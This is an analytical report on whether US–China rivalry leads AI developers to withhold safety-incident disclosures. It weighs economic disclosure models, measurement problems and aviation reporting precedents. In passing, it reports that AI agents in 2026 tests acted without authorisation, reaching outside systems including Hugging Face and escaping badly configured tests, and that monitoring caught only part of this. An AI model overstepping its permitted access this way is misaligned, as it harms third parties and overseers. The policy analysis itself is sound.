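# Does geopolitical rivalry discourage AI developers from disclosing safety incidents?

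## The claim and what evidence could test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers test their models for dangerous abilities and run them in large numbers on their own machines. When a test reveals something alarming, or a model does damage, the developer is usually the first to know. Governments, the owners of damaged systems and the public depend heavily on what the developer tells them. That dependence mattered in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real outside systems during tests, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of this activity came to light only months later, and nobody outside the companies knows how much has still not come to light.

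Geopolitical rivalry is one possible explanation for why AI developers disclose safety incidents late or not at all. The United States and China compete over AI, and a company that admits to an accident may help the other side. The claim is that developers report fewer dangerous results, or report them later, than they would if no foreign rival could exploit the reports. Showing that rivalry and silence both exist would not establish this, because the first might not cause the second.

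A geopolitical rival is a competing state together with its companies and media, whereas a commercial rival is just a competing company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how each type of rivalry creates pressure. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one, while a government may hold back safety measures if it thinks other countries are not adopting them. Only the second pressure supports the claim, although a Chinese company competing for an American company's customers exerts both.

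### Incidents and reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. It proposed a definition based on effects, covering events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. This report similarly defines a safety incident as an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted without authorisation in a way that could have caused it. Many of the 2026 incidents involved misalignment, meaning that a model acted in ways its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted.

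The claim also covers dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into computer systems. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) faces much the same choice about publishing a bad result as about disclosing an incident, even though nothing has happened yet.

Public disclosure informs everyone, including rivals, while a confidential report goes only to a regulator, a trusted third party or the people who can defend the affected systems. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both made commitments to confidential reporting, according to the Future of Life Institute's review of company commitments, *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Each undertook, in different terms, to inform government bodies when a model crossed certain danger thresholds. In *The California Report on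 Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also separate the question of what to disclose from that of whom to tell. They prefer public disclosure in many cases, because journalists, academics and citizens often spot harms first, but accept that some information should go only to an agency or an auditor.

If AI developers withhold safety incidents because they fear foreign rivals, that fear should reduce public disclosure far more than confidential reporting. A company that also hides an incident from its own regulator is probably worried about something else, unless it expects the regulator to leak the report.

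### Four ways a rival could exploit a disclosure

The least obvious way is to read the disclosure as a progress signal, meaning evidence of how advanced the developer is. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) presents an economic model of a laboratory deciding whether to warn, and assumes that dangerous findings turn up more often in more advanced projects. A rival that hears of one may then conclude that it is behind and speed up its own research, a response called pursuit here. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports a similar reaction from Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, who suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they too could feel the risks American companies were debating. Xu was responding to a whole debate rather than a single report, and his remark doesn't show that any developer changed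 its research plans. Still, rivals would be eager for such a signal. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes American experts disagreeing over how far China trails and what it may be keeping private, and Chinese analysts presumably face similar uncertainty about American laboratories.

The same signal could encourage disclosure. A company that wants customers or investors to think it is ahead may be glad to publish an alarming result. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", according to Ding.

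A rival could also copy a dangerous method from a disclosure. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it shared the details of unrepaired flaws through a restricted process so that attackers could not learn them from the announcement. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) raises a related concern that a serious study of the threat AI poses to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which the country would not want a rival to have.

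The third use is propaganda. On 18 September 2026, the Chinese state media newspaper Global Times said in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* that the executives' real motive was "maintaining market dominance".

Finally, a government could cite the disclosure to justify a ban or a trade restriction. Concern about American models such as Mythos strengthened Beijing's efforts to limit overseas access to China's own best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). A developer has a more obvious reason to worry that a rival government will restrict its products. China's Ministry of State Security has already warned local programmers about leaks and backdoors in the grey-market services they use to reach foreign models, according to Jiang's *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI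 models* (2026). That warning concerned the intermediaries, but an admitted accident at an American laboratory would give the ministry a stronger argument against the models themselves.

Of these uses, copying requires technical detail, which a developer can remove before publishing. Pursuit may require only knowing that the warning exists, and propaganda requires only a company to name. So a developer that fears copying can publish a redacted account, but one that fears pursuit or propaganda gains little from redaction and has more reason to say nothing in public.

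### Other reasons for silence

In October 2023 a pedestrian became stuck under a driverless taxi operated by the American company Cruise. The car stopped briefly, then pulled over and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise did not at first tell California's regulators about the second manoeuvre, according to *tracking critical infrastructure ai incidents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The case did not involve a foreign rival. Companies had reasons to keep quiet about accidents well before states began competing over AI, and at least six of those reasons apply to AI developers now.

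The simplest explanation for a developer's silence is that it has not noticed the incident. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of the 2026 incidents, reports that OpenAI's monitors covered 20 per cent of samples in the runs behind two of its published cases. At Anthropic, a first scan of test records missed one of four incidents. Any delay therefore has two parts. The detection lag runs from the incident to the developer's discovery of it, and the disclosure lag runs from that discovery to the public statement. Fear of a rival can lengthen the disclosure lag, but it does not explain the detection lag, except perhaps indirectly, if a race leaves less time for monitoring.

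Legal liability gives companies a reason not to keep written records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, argues that firms suppress what their own investigations find because the findings could be used as evidence of negligence. It draws on experience with cyberattack insurance, so applying the claim to AI is a plausible extrapolation. Wei and Heim similarly argue that a voluntary reporting scheme will not work well if the agency that receives the reports can also fine those who submit them.

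Investors give companies reasons both to withhold and to disclose safety problems. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate risk disclosures, quotes an annual filing from January 2024 in which a company warns that problems with AI could damage its reputation and expose it to lawsuits. A company about to sell shares has an obvious motive not to disclose a new incident that would confirm such a warning. But a share offering is also an occasion for candour about risk, and Thorbecke notes that Anthropic raised existential dangers in the prospectus for its own offering. However, general warnings like these are less damaging to a company than an account of a particular accident.

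Commercial rivalry is the explanation most easily confused with the geopolitical one. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the term "safety hoarding" for a laboratory's habit of keeping safety work from competitors. It cites a 2025 study of self-driving car companies that were reluctant to share crash data for competitive reasons. Much of Ding's argument also applies to commercial rivalry, because the second laboratory in the model is a competitor that could be in the same country or a rival one.

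Domestic politics can also discourage disclosure. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department effectively banned Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, and two weeks later the administration approved a limited release, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* (2026). A developer that saw this might hesitate to publish the next dangerous result because it feared its own government's response, rather than a foreign rival's.

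Lastly, there may be no standard that requires a report. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", but Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that even the Hugging Face breach arguably fell outside the definition. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena add that where reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that do not.

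Several of these causes can operate at once, and rivalry can work through them. For example, a government worried about losing a race might press its companies not to disclose incidents, which would make domestic politics and geopolitics hard to separate. In that case, it is useful to ask whether the pressure would remain without the foreign rival.

### The measurement problem

Unreported incidents are invisible, so the number of reports says little by itself. The number a developer publishes is the product of three quantities:

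published reports = incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents published

A company that publishes ten incident reports in a year may have had ten incidents, and noticed and published all of them. It may also have had fifty incidents, noticed only ten and published those, or it may have noticed all fifty and published only ten. Outsiders can't tell from the number of reports whether the company is comparatively safe, bad at noticing incidents or concealing them. Only the share of noticed incidents that a company publishes bears on the claim, and outsiders can rarely observe it.

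An October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 (3.6 per cent) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relayed the caveat that the companies could have run tests privately. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026) reported the same finding under a headline accusing China's AI giants of hiding the truth. The count can't show whether the companies hid results or had nothing to report, or even how many tests took place.

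Incident databases do not solve the problem. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, relies on media reports and public submissions, so it leans towards newsworthy cases. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' policies on reporting flaws, points out that companies may quietly repair technical flaws or never detect the attacker. Criminologists call unrecorded crime the "dark figure". Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the term to AI and add that the company running the agent also controls the record, the labels and the timing.

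Outsiders can slightly reduce the number of incidents that go unrecorded. Transluce, an independent laboratory, searched public traces of agent activity and moved the earliest known case from May 2026 back to March, and possibly to November 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of its own tests. Including the total number of runs lets readers calculate how often things go wrong, which they can't do from a list of incidents alone.

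Ding suggests comparing voluntary public warnings with confidential logs of every test, held by an oversight body under a legal mandate. The gap between the two would measure withholding directly. A switch from voluntary to compulsory reporting could also help test the claim, provided it did not coincide with a jump in technical progress. But a company that must report whatever it finds may decide to look for problems less.

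### Five signs that would favour the geopolitical explanation

Without such logs, the evidence has to come from patterns in which incidents companies disclose, to whom, and when. Five patterns would favour the geopolitical explanation, though each could also have a cause unrelated to geopolitical rivalry.

1. Developers withhold incidents that would help a foreign rival more often than equally embarrassing incidents that would not. Lawyers and investors care mainly about embarrassment and harm, so a gap between the two groups would point to rivals of some kind. Showing that the rivals are foreign takes a further step. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of American developers, agreed in March 2025 to share information about dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities among themselves, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response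 for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes. If a company gave a finding to its domestic competitors and still kept it from the public, fear of those competitors would be a poor explanation.

2. Reporting rises when reports are hidden from rivals. This is probably the easiest sign to look for, because legislators create and change confidential channels on known dates. It is also easy to over-read, since a channel closed to Beijing is normally closed to plaintiffs, shareholders and journalists too. The most telling case would be a channel that kept reports from foreign governments while leaving the company open to lawsuits at home.

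3. Developers readily disclose incidents that put the blame on the rival state. A report that foreign government hackers misused a model embarrasses the other side and makes the developer look vigilant. But companies also publish cases of misuse in general, where the fault lies with an outsider; the Future of Life Institute review lists an Anthropic report on people who tried to exploit its Claude models. The fair comparison is with misuse by ordinary criminals. If state hackers and fraudsters get equal publicity, geopolitics adds nothing.

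4. Insiders cite foreign rivals as a reason. Internal messages and testimony under oath deserve more weight here than speeches, because "China would benefit" is a convenient argument for any company that dislikes disclosure on other grounds. The Frontier Model Forum, explaining what deters companies from sharing safety information, names regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage and legal liability. Foreign states do not appear on that list, unless one reads them into "competitive disadvantage". This is modest evidence against the claim, since the document concerns sharing among companies and not publication to the world.

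5. Disclosure falls when tension rises. New export controls or a diplomatic crisis would have to precede a drop in reports, or a longer disclosure lag, with the number of incidents and the quality of monitoring roughly constant. In 2026 very little was constant. More capable models, new state laws and preparations for share offerings all arrived within months of one another, so a fall in reporting at a tense moment could have several causes. A comparison with developers in countries outside the rivalry would help, because they face many of the same commercial and technical changes without the same foreign adversary.

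## Theory: models of a laboratory deciding whether to warn

In the simplest economic models of disclosure, people with private information end up revealing all of it, even when it is bad. A laboratory that keeps a dangerous finding to itself must be in a situation that those models leave out, such as having a rival who could exploit the finding.

### Why silence should unravel

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom analysed a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can conceal any of them but can't lie, perhaps because a demonstration would expose the lie. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that whatever he withholds is very unfavourable, so his best strategy is to reveal everything that bears on the purchase. Milgrom credits Grossman with essentially the same argument, published in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure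 about Product Quality* (1981).

Suppose products have qualities from 1 to 10, and buyers who hear nothing assume an average product. The seller of a 10 gains by proving it. Buyers then infer that any silent seller has a 9 or less, so the seller of a 9 gains by proving it too, and so on until only the seller of a 1 has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. If it happened in AI, companies with clean test results would publish them, customers would treat a missing result as a bad one, and companies with moderately bad results would publish to avoid looking worse.

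Unravelling happens only if the audience knows there is something to withhold. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can in effect check a seller's claim to have reported everything it knows, but nobody outside an AI company can check such a claim. A company that reports no incidents may have had none, failed to detect them, or concealed them, so outsiders can't safely assume the worst.

Disclosure costs also stop the unravelling. Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure has a fixed cost, firms disclose only news above some threshold, which rises with the cost (summarised in Richardson, 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*). Suppose a firm's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and disclosure costs 10. Firms worth less than 20 stay silent. Investors value each silent firm at 10, the average of the silent group, so a firm worth exactly 20 ends up with 10 whether or not it discloses.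 If disclosure costs 25, the threshold rises to 50 and half of all firms stay silent.

A rival's reaction is one such cost. In these terms, the geopolitical claim is that foreign rivals make disclosure costly enough to keep a noticeable number of findings below the threshold for disclosure. But a dangerous finding is hard to place on a scale from bad news to good, because it is bad news about safety and often good news about the developer's technical capability.

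Organizations with good news sometimes stay silent too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. In Ding's model of AI warnings, the most advanced laboratories also disclose least, although for a different reason.

### A warning with two audiences

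Ding's model has two players, a laboratory and its rival. The laboratory tests its technology and privately learns whether the test produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability (the hazard state) and whether the project has reached an advanced milestone (the progress state). It then decides whether to publish a warning. The rival sees only whether a warning appeared, and either keeps to its planned schedule or "pursues" by bringing forward its next research investment.

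The laboratory can warn only if it has evidence of a danger. The warning proves that the danger is real, but it contains no technical instructions or performance figures. Outside defenders respond to it, for instance by patching vulnerable software. But the warning also signals that the laboratory's project is advanced. In the paper's numerical example, 20 per cent of projects have a dangerous finding. Of those, 70 per cent are advanced, compared with 10 per cent of the rest.

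The rival's payoff from speeding up after a warning is:

gain from pursuit = value of catching up − cost of accelerating − added accident risk

In the example, catching up is worth 10 if the laboratory is advanced and 0 if it isn't. Accelerating costs 3. The confirmed hazard adds another 3, because the rival would also suffer in an accident. Pursuing an advanced laboratory therefore gains the rival 4, and pursuing a less advanced one loses it 6. It breaks even when it puts the chance that the laboratory is advanced at 60 per cent. This is the pursuit threshold, which Ding writes as

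u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

where c is the cost of accelerating, h is the added accident risk, and v_H and v_L are the values of catching up with an advanced and a less advanced laboratory. With no news at all, the rival would expect to lose 1.4 by accelerating, so it keeps to its schedule.

The laboratory's payoff from a warning is:

gain from warning = return to reporting − cost of reporting − (chance of pursuit × loss from pursuit)

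The return is the protection the laboratory gets from the defenders' work, plus any outside reward such as publicity or a subsidy. The cost of reporting includes independent validation and the removal of sensitive details, among other things. In the example, this cost is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 12. Pursuit costs an advanced laboratory 3 and a less advanced one only 1, because the advanced laboratory has a lead to lose.

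Advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often because of this difference in losses. If the return is 4 and the reporting cost is 3, a less advanced laboratory warns and an advanced one stays silent, even though both have the same evidence.

### Why the rival pursues some warnings and not others

Suppose the return to reporting is 4 and the rival ignores every warning. Both kinds of laboratory would then report whenever reporting cost them less than 4, which is a third of the time. Advanced laboratories would issue 70 per cent of the warnings, above the 60 per cent threshold, so the rival would do better to pursue than to ignore the warnings.

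If the rival pursued every warning, advanced laboratories would report only 8.33 per cent of their dangerous findings and other laboratories 25 per cent. Fewer than 44 per cent of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, and pursuing warnings would lose the rival money.

In equilibrium, therefore, the rival pursues 60.61 per cent of warnings. At that rate, advanced laboratories report 18.18 per cent of their dangerous findings and other laboratories report 28.28 per cent, so 60 per cent of warnings come from advanced laboratories. With that share, the rival has no reason to pursue more or fewer warnings. Real companies don't choose their research plans at random, but Ding gets a similar pattern when rivals have different costs of acceleration, so that some pursue warnings and others don't.

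In Ding's example, two-thirds of dangerous findings would go unreported even if the rival never responded to warnings, because reporting them would do the laboratory more harm than good. Fear of pursuit raises the unreported share to about 79 per cent, so rivalry accounts for about 12 of the 79 unreported findings in every 100. Ding chose these numbers for illustration, so the 12 is not a real-world estimate. But the example shows that even in a model built around rivalry, most non-reporting can have a cause other than rivalry.

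Ding also describes a more extreme possibility, in which the whole industry may say nothing if reporting brings laboratories too little benefit, because every laboratory expects the rival to treat any warning as a sure sign of progress. Ding considers this outcome fragile because the less advanced laboratories have the most to gain from issuing a warning when no one else does, so a rival that received an unexpected warning ought to suspect that it came from one of them.

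There is some evidence that companies respond to signs of progress by others. Ding cites OpenAI's account that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But this was a rumour about mathematics, not a safety warning. Ding accepts that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's release schedule.

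### Rewards, confidential reports and accident risk

The model suggests that rewarding companies for warnings, with money or protection from penalties, could backfire on a government that wants more warnings. The table shows Ding's results for a return of 4, a return of 7, and a return of 4 with a confidential channel also available.

| | Return of 4, public warnings only | Return of 7, public warnings only | Return of 4, with a confidential channel |
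|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous findings that advanced laboratories report | 18.18% | 33.33% | 31.25% |
| Dangerous findings that other laboratories report | 28.28% | 50.00% | 32.64% |
| Public warnings that come from advanced laboratories | 60.00% | 60.87% | 60.00% |
| Public warnings that trigger pursuit | 60.61% | 100.00% | 8.33% |
| Change in accident probability (percentage points) | −0.0244 | +0.0767 | −0.1593 |

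Raising the return from 4 to 7 greatly increases reporting, but it also leads the rival to pursue every warning. A larger return persuades more of the advanced laboratories to report, which would make each warning better evidence of progress. The rival responds by pursuing more often, which deters just enough advanced laboratories to keep their share of warnings at 60 per cent. The share rises only once the return passes 6.6, when the rival is already pursuing every warning. Checking that the warnings were accurate and came from the same mix of laboratories as before would not reveal the increase in pursuit.

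The extra warnings are worth having only if they reduce the risk of an accident. In the example, each warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, through the defenders' work, and each pursuit by the rival raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce risk on balance as long as the rival pursues fewer than three-quarters of them. Risk is lowest when the return is 2.475. If the return exceeds 4.95, risk would be lower if nobody could issue public warnings.

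In the model, a warning that brings the laboratory no other reward always lowers the risk of an accident. A laboratory that gains only this lower risk will warn only if it expects the defenders' work to reduce its risk by more than pursuit increases it. The accident would hit both companies, so a warning that reduces one company's risk also reduces the other's. Ding notes an exception, where a warning protects the laboratory's own users while pursuit endangers other people whose losses the laboratory doesn't count.

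This result is reassuring but applies to few warnings. Without outside rewards, the return in the example is 0.75, and advanced laboratories report about 3.4 per cent of their dangerous findings. When the return is 4, outside rewards account for 3.25 of it. Companies probably receive such rewards for real warnings too, as attention from customers and investors. In those cases, a company's willingness to warn is no longer evidence that the warning makes anyone safer.

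The confidential channel does much better. Ding supposes that a laboratory can report to defenders without the rival finding out. The report reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers the probability of an accident by 2 percentage points instead of 3, and the return falls from 4 to 3.75. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report use this channel, while all the less advanced ones still warn publicly.

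The rival pursues public warnings less often because advanced laboratories can now report confidentially instead. An advanced laboratory gives up 0.25 by reporting confidentially, and it loses 3 whenever the rival pursues. If the rival pursued more than one public warning in twelve, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, and the rival would be pursuing only laboratories that had no lead. The rival therefore pursues no more than one in twelve, and the reduction in accidents is more than six times as large as before.

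In the example, a confidential channel increases public warnings from about 21 to 24 in every 100 dangerous findings, because warning in public now has less of a downside. Researchers could therefore detect part of the effect by counting public warnings, even if the confidential reports stayed secret. All of this assumes that the channel never leaks, which is a strong assumption when the rival has an intelligence service.

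### Warnings that the rival does not believe

In Ding's model, the rival accepts that the danger is real. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), drops that assumption. In its model, two competing laboratories each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to pay for a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The receiving laboratory may suspect that the other is exaggerating the risk, perhaps to slow it down.

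The model's first main result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, in which both laboratories wait for too high a level of risk before acting because they fear losing their position in the race. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. The second is that a laboratory that discloses selectively to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in the evidence it shares. A warning is most credible to a rival that is nearly able to verify it.

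This creates a problem when combined with Ding's argument, because the rival best able to check a warning is one with similar technology, and that rival is probably also the best placed to catch up. A laboratory may therefore be least willing to inform the rival most likely to believe it.

Disbelief could also make pursuit more likely. In Ding's example, the confirmed danger deters the rival by adding 3 to the cost of accelerating. A rival that believed the laboratory had found something impressive but thought the danger overblown would leave out the extra 3, and its pursuit threshold would fall from 60 to 30 per cent. The rival then pursues every warning at a return of 4, and advanced laboratories report only 8.33 per cent of their dangerous findings, less than half as many as before. This seems a realistic worry between the United States and China, because Chinese state media have already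 dismissed American safety warnings as a way to protect market share.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic and argues that even a real disaster probably wouldn't slow a race. In its model, a limited accident (a "warning shot") may convince both sides that the technology is more destructive than they had thought. But because the winner takes nearly everything, the accident barely changes the pressure to deploy first, and under some beliefs it speeds up the race. The exception is an accident severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for instance by imposing liability. If this is right, a laboratory shouldn't expect a warning to restrain its foreign rivals, but it would still have a reason to warn defenders and could do so confidentially.

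### What states do when they learn how far ahead a rival is

Models of international technology races describe what happens once a state knows its rival's progress, regardless of how it found out. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each state starts with some level of research capability and chooses how much to spend on safety. Safety spending reduces its performance in the race. The winner deploys the technology, and the less it spent on safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states.

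The outcome also depends on decisiveness, which is how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race, and enmity, which is how much a state loses when its rival wins safely. Enmity ranges from just above 0 to 1, where the rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then compared a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little chance of winning and the leader has room to be careful, but states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In their main simulation, public capabilities are safer than private ones up to a decisiveness of 6 and more dangerous above it. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when progress is unpredictable, and high near the end.

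Both historical cases in the paper fit the idea that revealing progress provokes a race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that the Soviet Union was close to it or ahead. President Eisenhower, who had given the speed of the American satellite programme a low priority, reversed course, and the first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme, had a weapon by 1979, and did not prompt its rivals to build their own.

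The missile race of the same period does not fit it. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but the Soviet Union kept its real numbers secret. The US Air Force privately believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. These cases illustrate the model and don't really test it, but the missile race shows that secrecy can cause the acceleration people fear from disclosure.

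A safety warning could therefore calm a foreign rival or provoke it. Ding reaches a similar conclusion when the laboratory's lead is too large to overcome. News of progress then discourages the rival, and advanced laboratories have more reason to warn. Under this theory, rivalry would discourage warnings mainly when the two countries are nearly level, and American companies would withhold more as Chinese companies catch up. Testing this would require a reliable measure of the gap, but experts disagree about its size.

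Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag. If so, a warning reveals the most when the model is still unreleased. Once the model is on sale, rivals can test it themselves, so fear that they will try to catch up is no longer a good reason to keep an old incident secret. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states competing to build superintelligence and finds that they race harder when they are sure the technology is possible. A dangerous finding might therefore encourage racing by making states more certain of this, even if it revealed nothing about who was ahead.

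Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more hopeful about openness. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories get through the critical period in 18 months, while under a common rule on research it would take 69. This result is compatible with Ding's because the two models concern different kinds of disclosure. Ding's warning reveals to a rival that a lead exists without providing the means to catch up, while Gan's universal publication removes the lead. One country's companies could not achieve this alone, and Gan finds that one laboratory's restraint has much less effect than a common rule.

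### When the rival is a foreign state

To support the claim that geopolitical rivalry discourages disclosure, a model needs both rival states and a decision about whether to disclose. Emery-Xu and colleagues model rival states but leave voluntary disclosure to future work. Ding models the decision to disclose, but the rival in the model need not be a state.

Many of the same pressures exist without a foreign rival. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do a wide range of intellectual work. In the model, adding firms increases speed and reduces safety, whatever the firms' nationality. A public warning also reaches domestic and foreign competitors at the same time. If American competitors would pursue the technology anyway, a foreign competitor matters only for the additional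 loss it causes.

That additional loss could be large, because enmity between states can be far greater than enmity between companies. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a formula for the extreme case, in which capabilities are public and even the smallest lead wins the race. The leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.45, the leader accepts a 50 per cent chance of disaster if enmity is 0.9, and no chance if enmity is 0.45 or less. Senior American officials speak as though enmity were close to the maximum. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

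But the company deciding whether to warn would bear only part of the national loss. It cares about its customers, contracts and share price. If the United States lost its lead, most of the harm to national security would fall on other people. Foreign rivalry therefore discourages a warning only so far as the company's leaders care about the national interest, or the government makes them act as if they did. Commercially, a Chinese laboratory that can't sell to an American company's customers may be less of a threat than another American laboratory. The geopolitical explanation looks stronger when a government has some say over whether findings are disclosed.

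A state whose spies have already penetrated a laboratory learns nothing about its progress from a warning, so the laboratory gains nothing by staying silent. Emery-Xu and colleagues accordingly treat information as public when spying makes secrecy impossible. The same spies might also read confidential reports, which would remove much of the benefit of Ding's confidential channel. A company that thought a foreign government already had its secrets would have less reason to hide an incident from that government, though it might still want to hide it from everyone else.

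Ding's model leaves out propaganda. The rival can respond to a warning only by accelerating, whereas a foreign state can also use it to embarrass the company or the country. The simplest way to include this would be a fixed penalty for every public warning, the same for all laboratories. In Ding's example, with a return of 4, a penalty of 1 would cut reporting by a quarter for both kinds of laboratory, to 13.64 per cent for advanced ones and 21.21 per cent for the rest. The rival would also pursue less often, after 45.45 per cent of warnings, because fewer advanced laboratories would be reporting.

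If companies fear that rivals will try to catch up, they should therefore withhold findings that show how advanced they are, and the leading companies should withhold the most. If they fear propaganda instead, even companies well behind the frontier would withhold whatever makes them look careless, including failures that reveal nothing about their progress.

Ding's model concerns evidence of dangerous capabilities, but many safety incidents are closer to ordinary accidents. When an agent escapes from a badly configured test, a rival may learn more about the developer's carelessness than about its progress. In Ding's example, 70 per cent of the projects with dangerous findings are advanced. If that figure were 60 per cent or lower, the rival would never pursue, and both kinds of laboratory would report a third of their findings, as they would with no rival watching. The theory shows that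 a rival's reaction could keep a laboratory from reporting. But lowering one assumed number by ten percentage points removes the effect, so estimating its real size requires evidence of what companies and governments have done.

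## Evidence from aviation: when crews, manufacturers and states report danger

Aviation has fifty years of records on who reports danger and how reporting changes when the rules change. Most of these records concern pilots and air traffic controllers, who have no foreign rival to fear, so they suggest how much underreporting can occur without geopolitical rivalry. The crash of a Chinese airliner in 2022 and the design of the Boeing 737 MAX are closer to the AI case, because a state or a large manufacturer had something to lose.

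### How the American system works

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

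The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and ran it for about a year with little result. Pilots did not trust it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, attributes some of this distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, whose participants believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. The FAA then asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

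Anyone involved in a flight can send NASA an account of a mistake or a hazard. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter for more detail. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved, returns the strip with the reporter's name on it as a receipt, and destroys the original. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. In one early case, two pilots reported that controllers near Las Vegas had steered them towards high ground at 3,500 feet. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures.

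The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) also sets out a limited waiver for reporters who broke a rule. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent, they had no other violations in the previous five years, and they sent the report within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that reveals incompetence, and NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA can't use any other report as evidence, though it can act on what it learns from other sources.

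The US Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million in total.

### Did protection raise reporting?

Eisenbraun says that reports rose roughly tenfold when NASA took over the system. The FAA seems to have waived penalties from the start, so the rise probably had more to do with NASA running the system than with immunity. The main pilots' and controllers' organisations had also agreed to recommend the new system to their members, after the FAA promised to keep the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft out of the database.

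Immunity mattered too, at least in an FAA programme for reporting near collisions that ran from 1968 to 1971. After about a year the agency withdrew immunity. Reports fell sharply, and the agency abandoned the programme.

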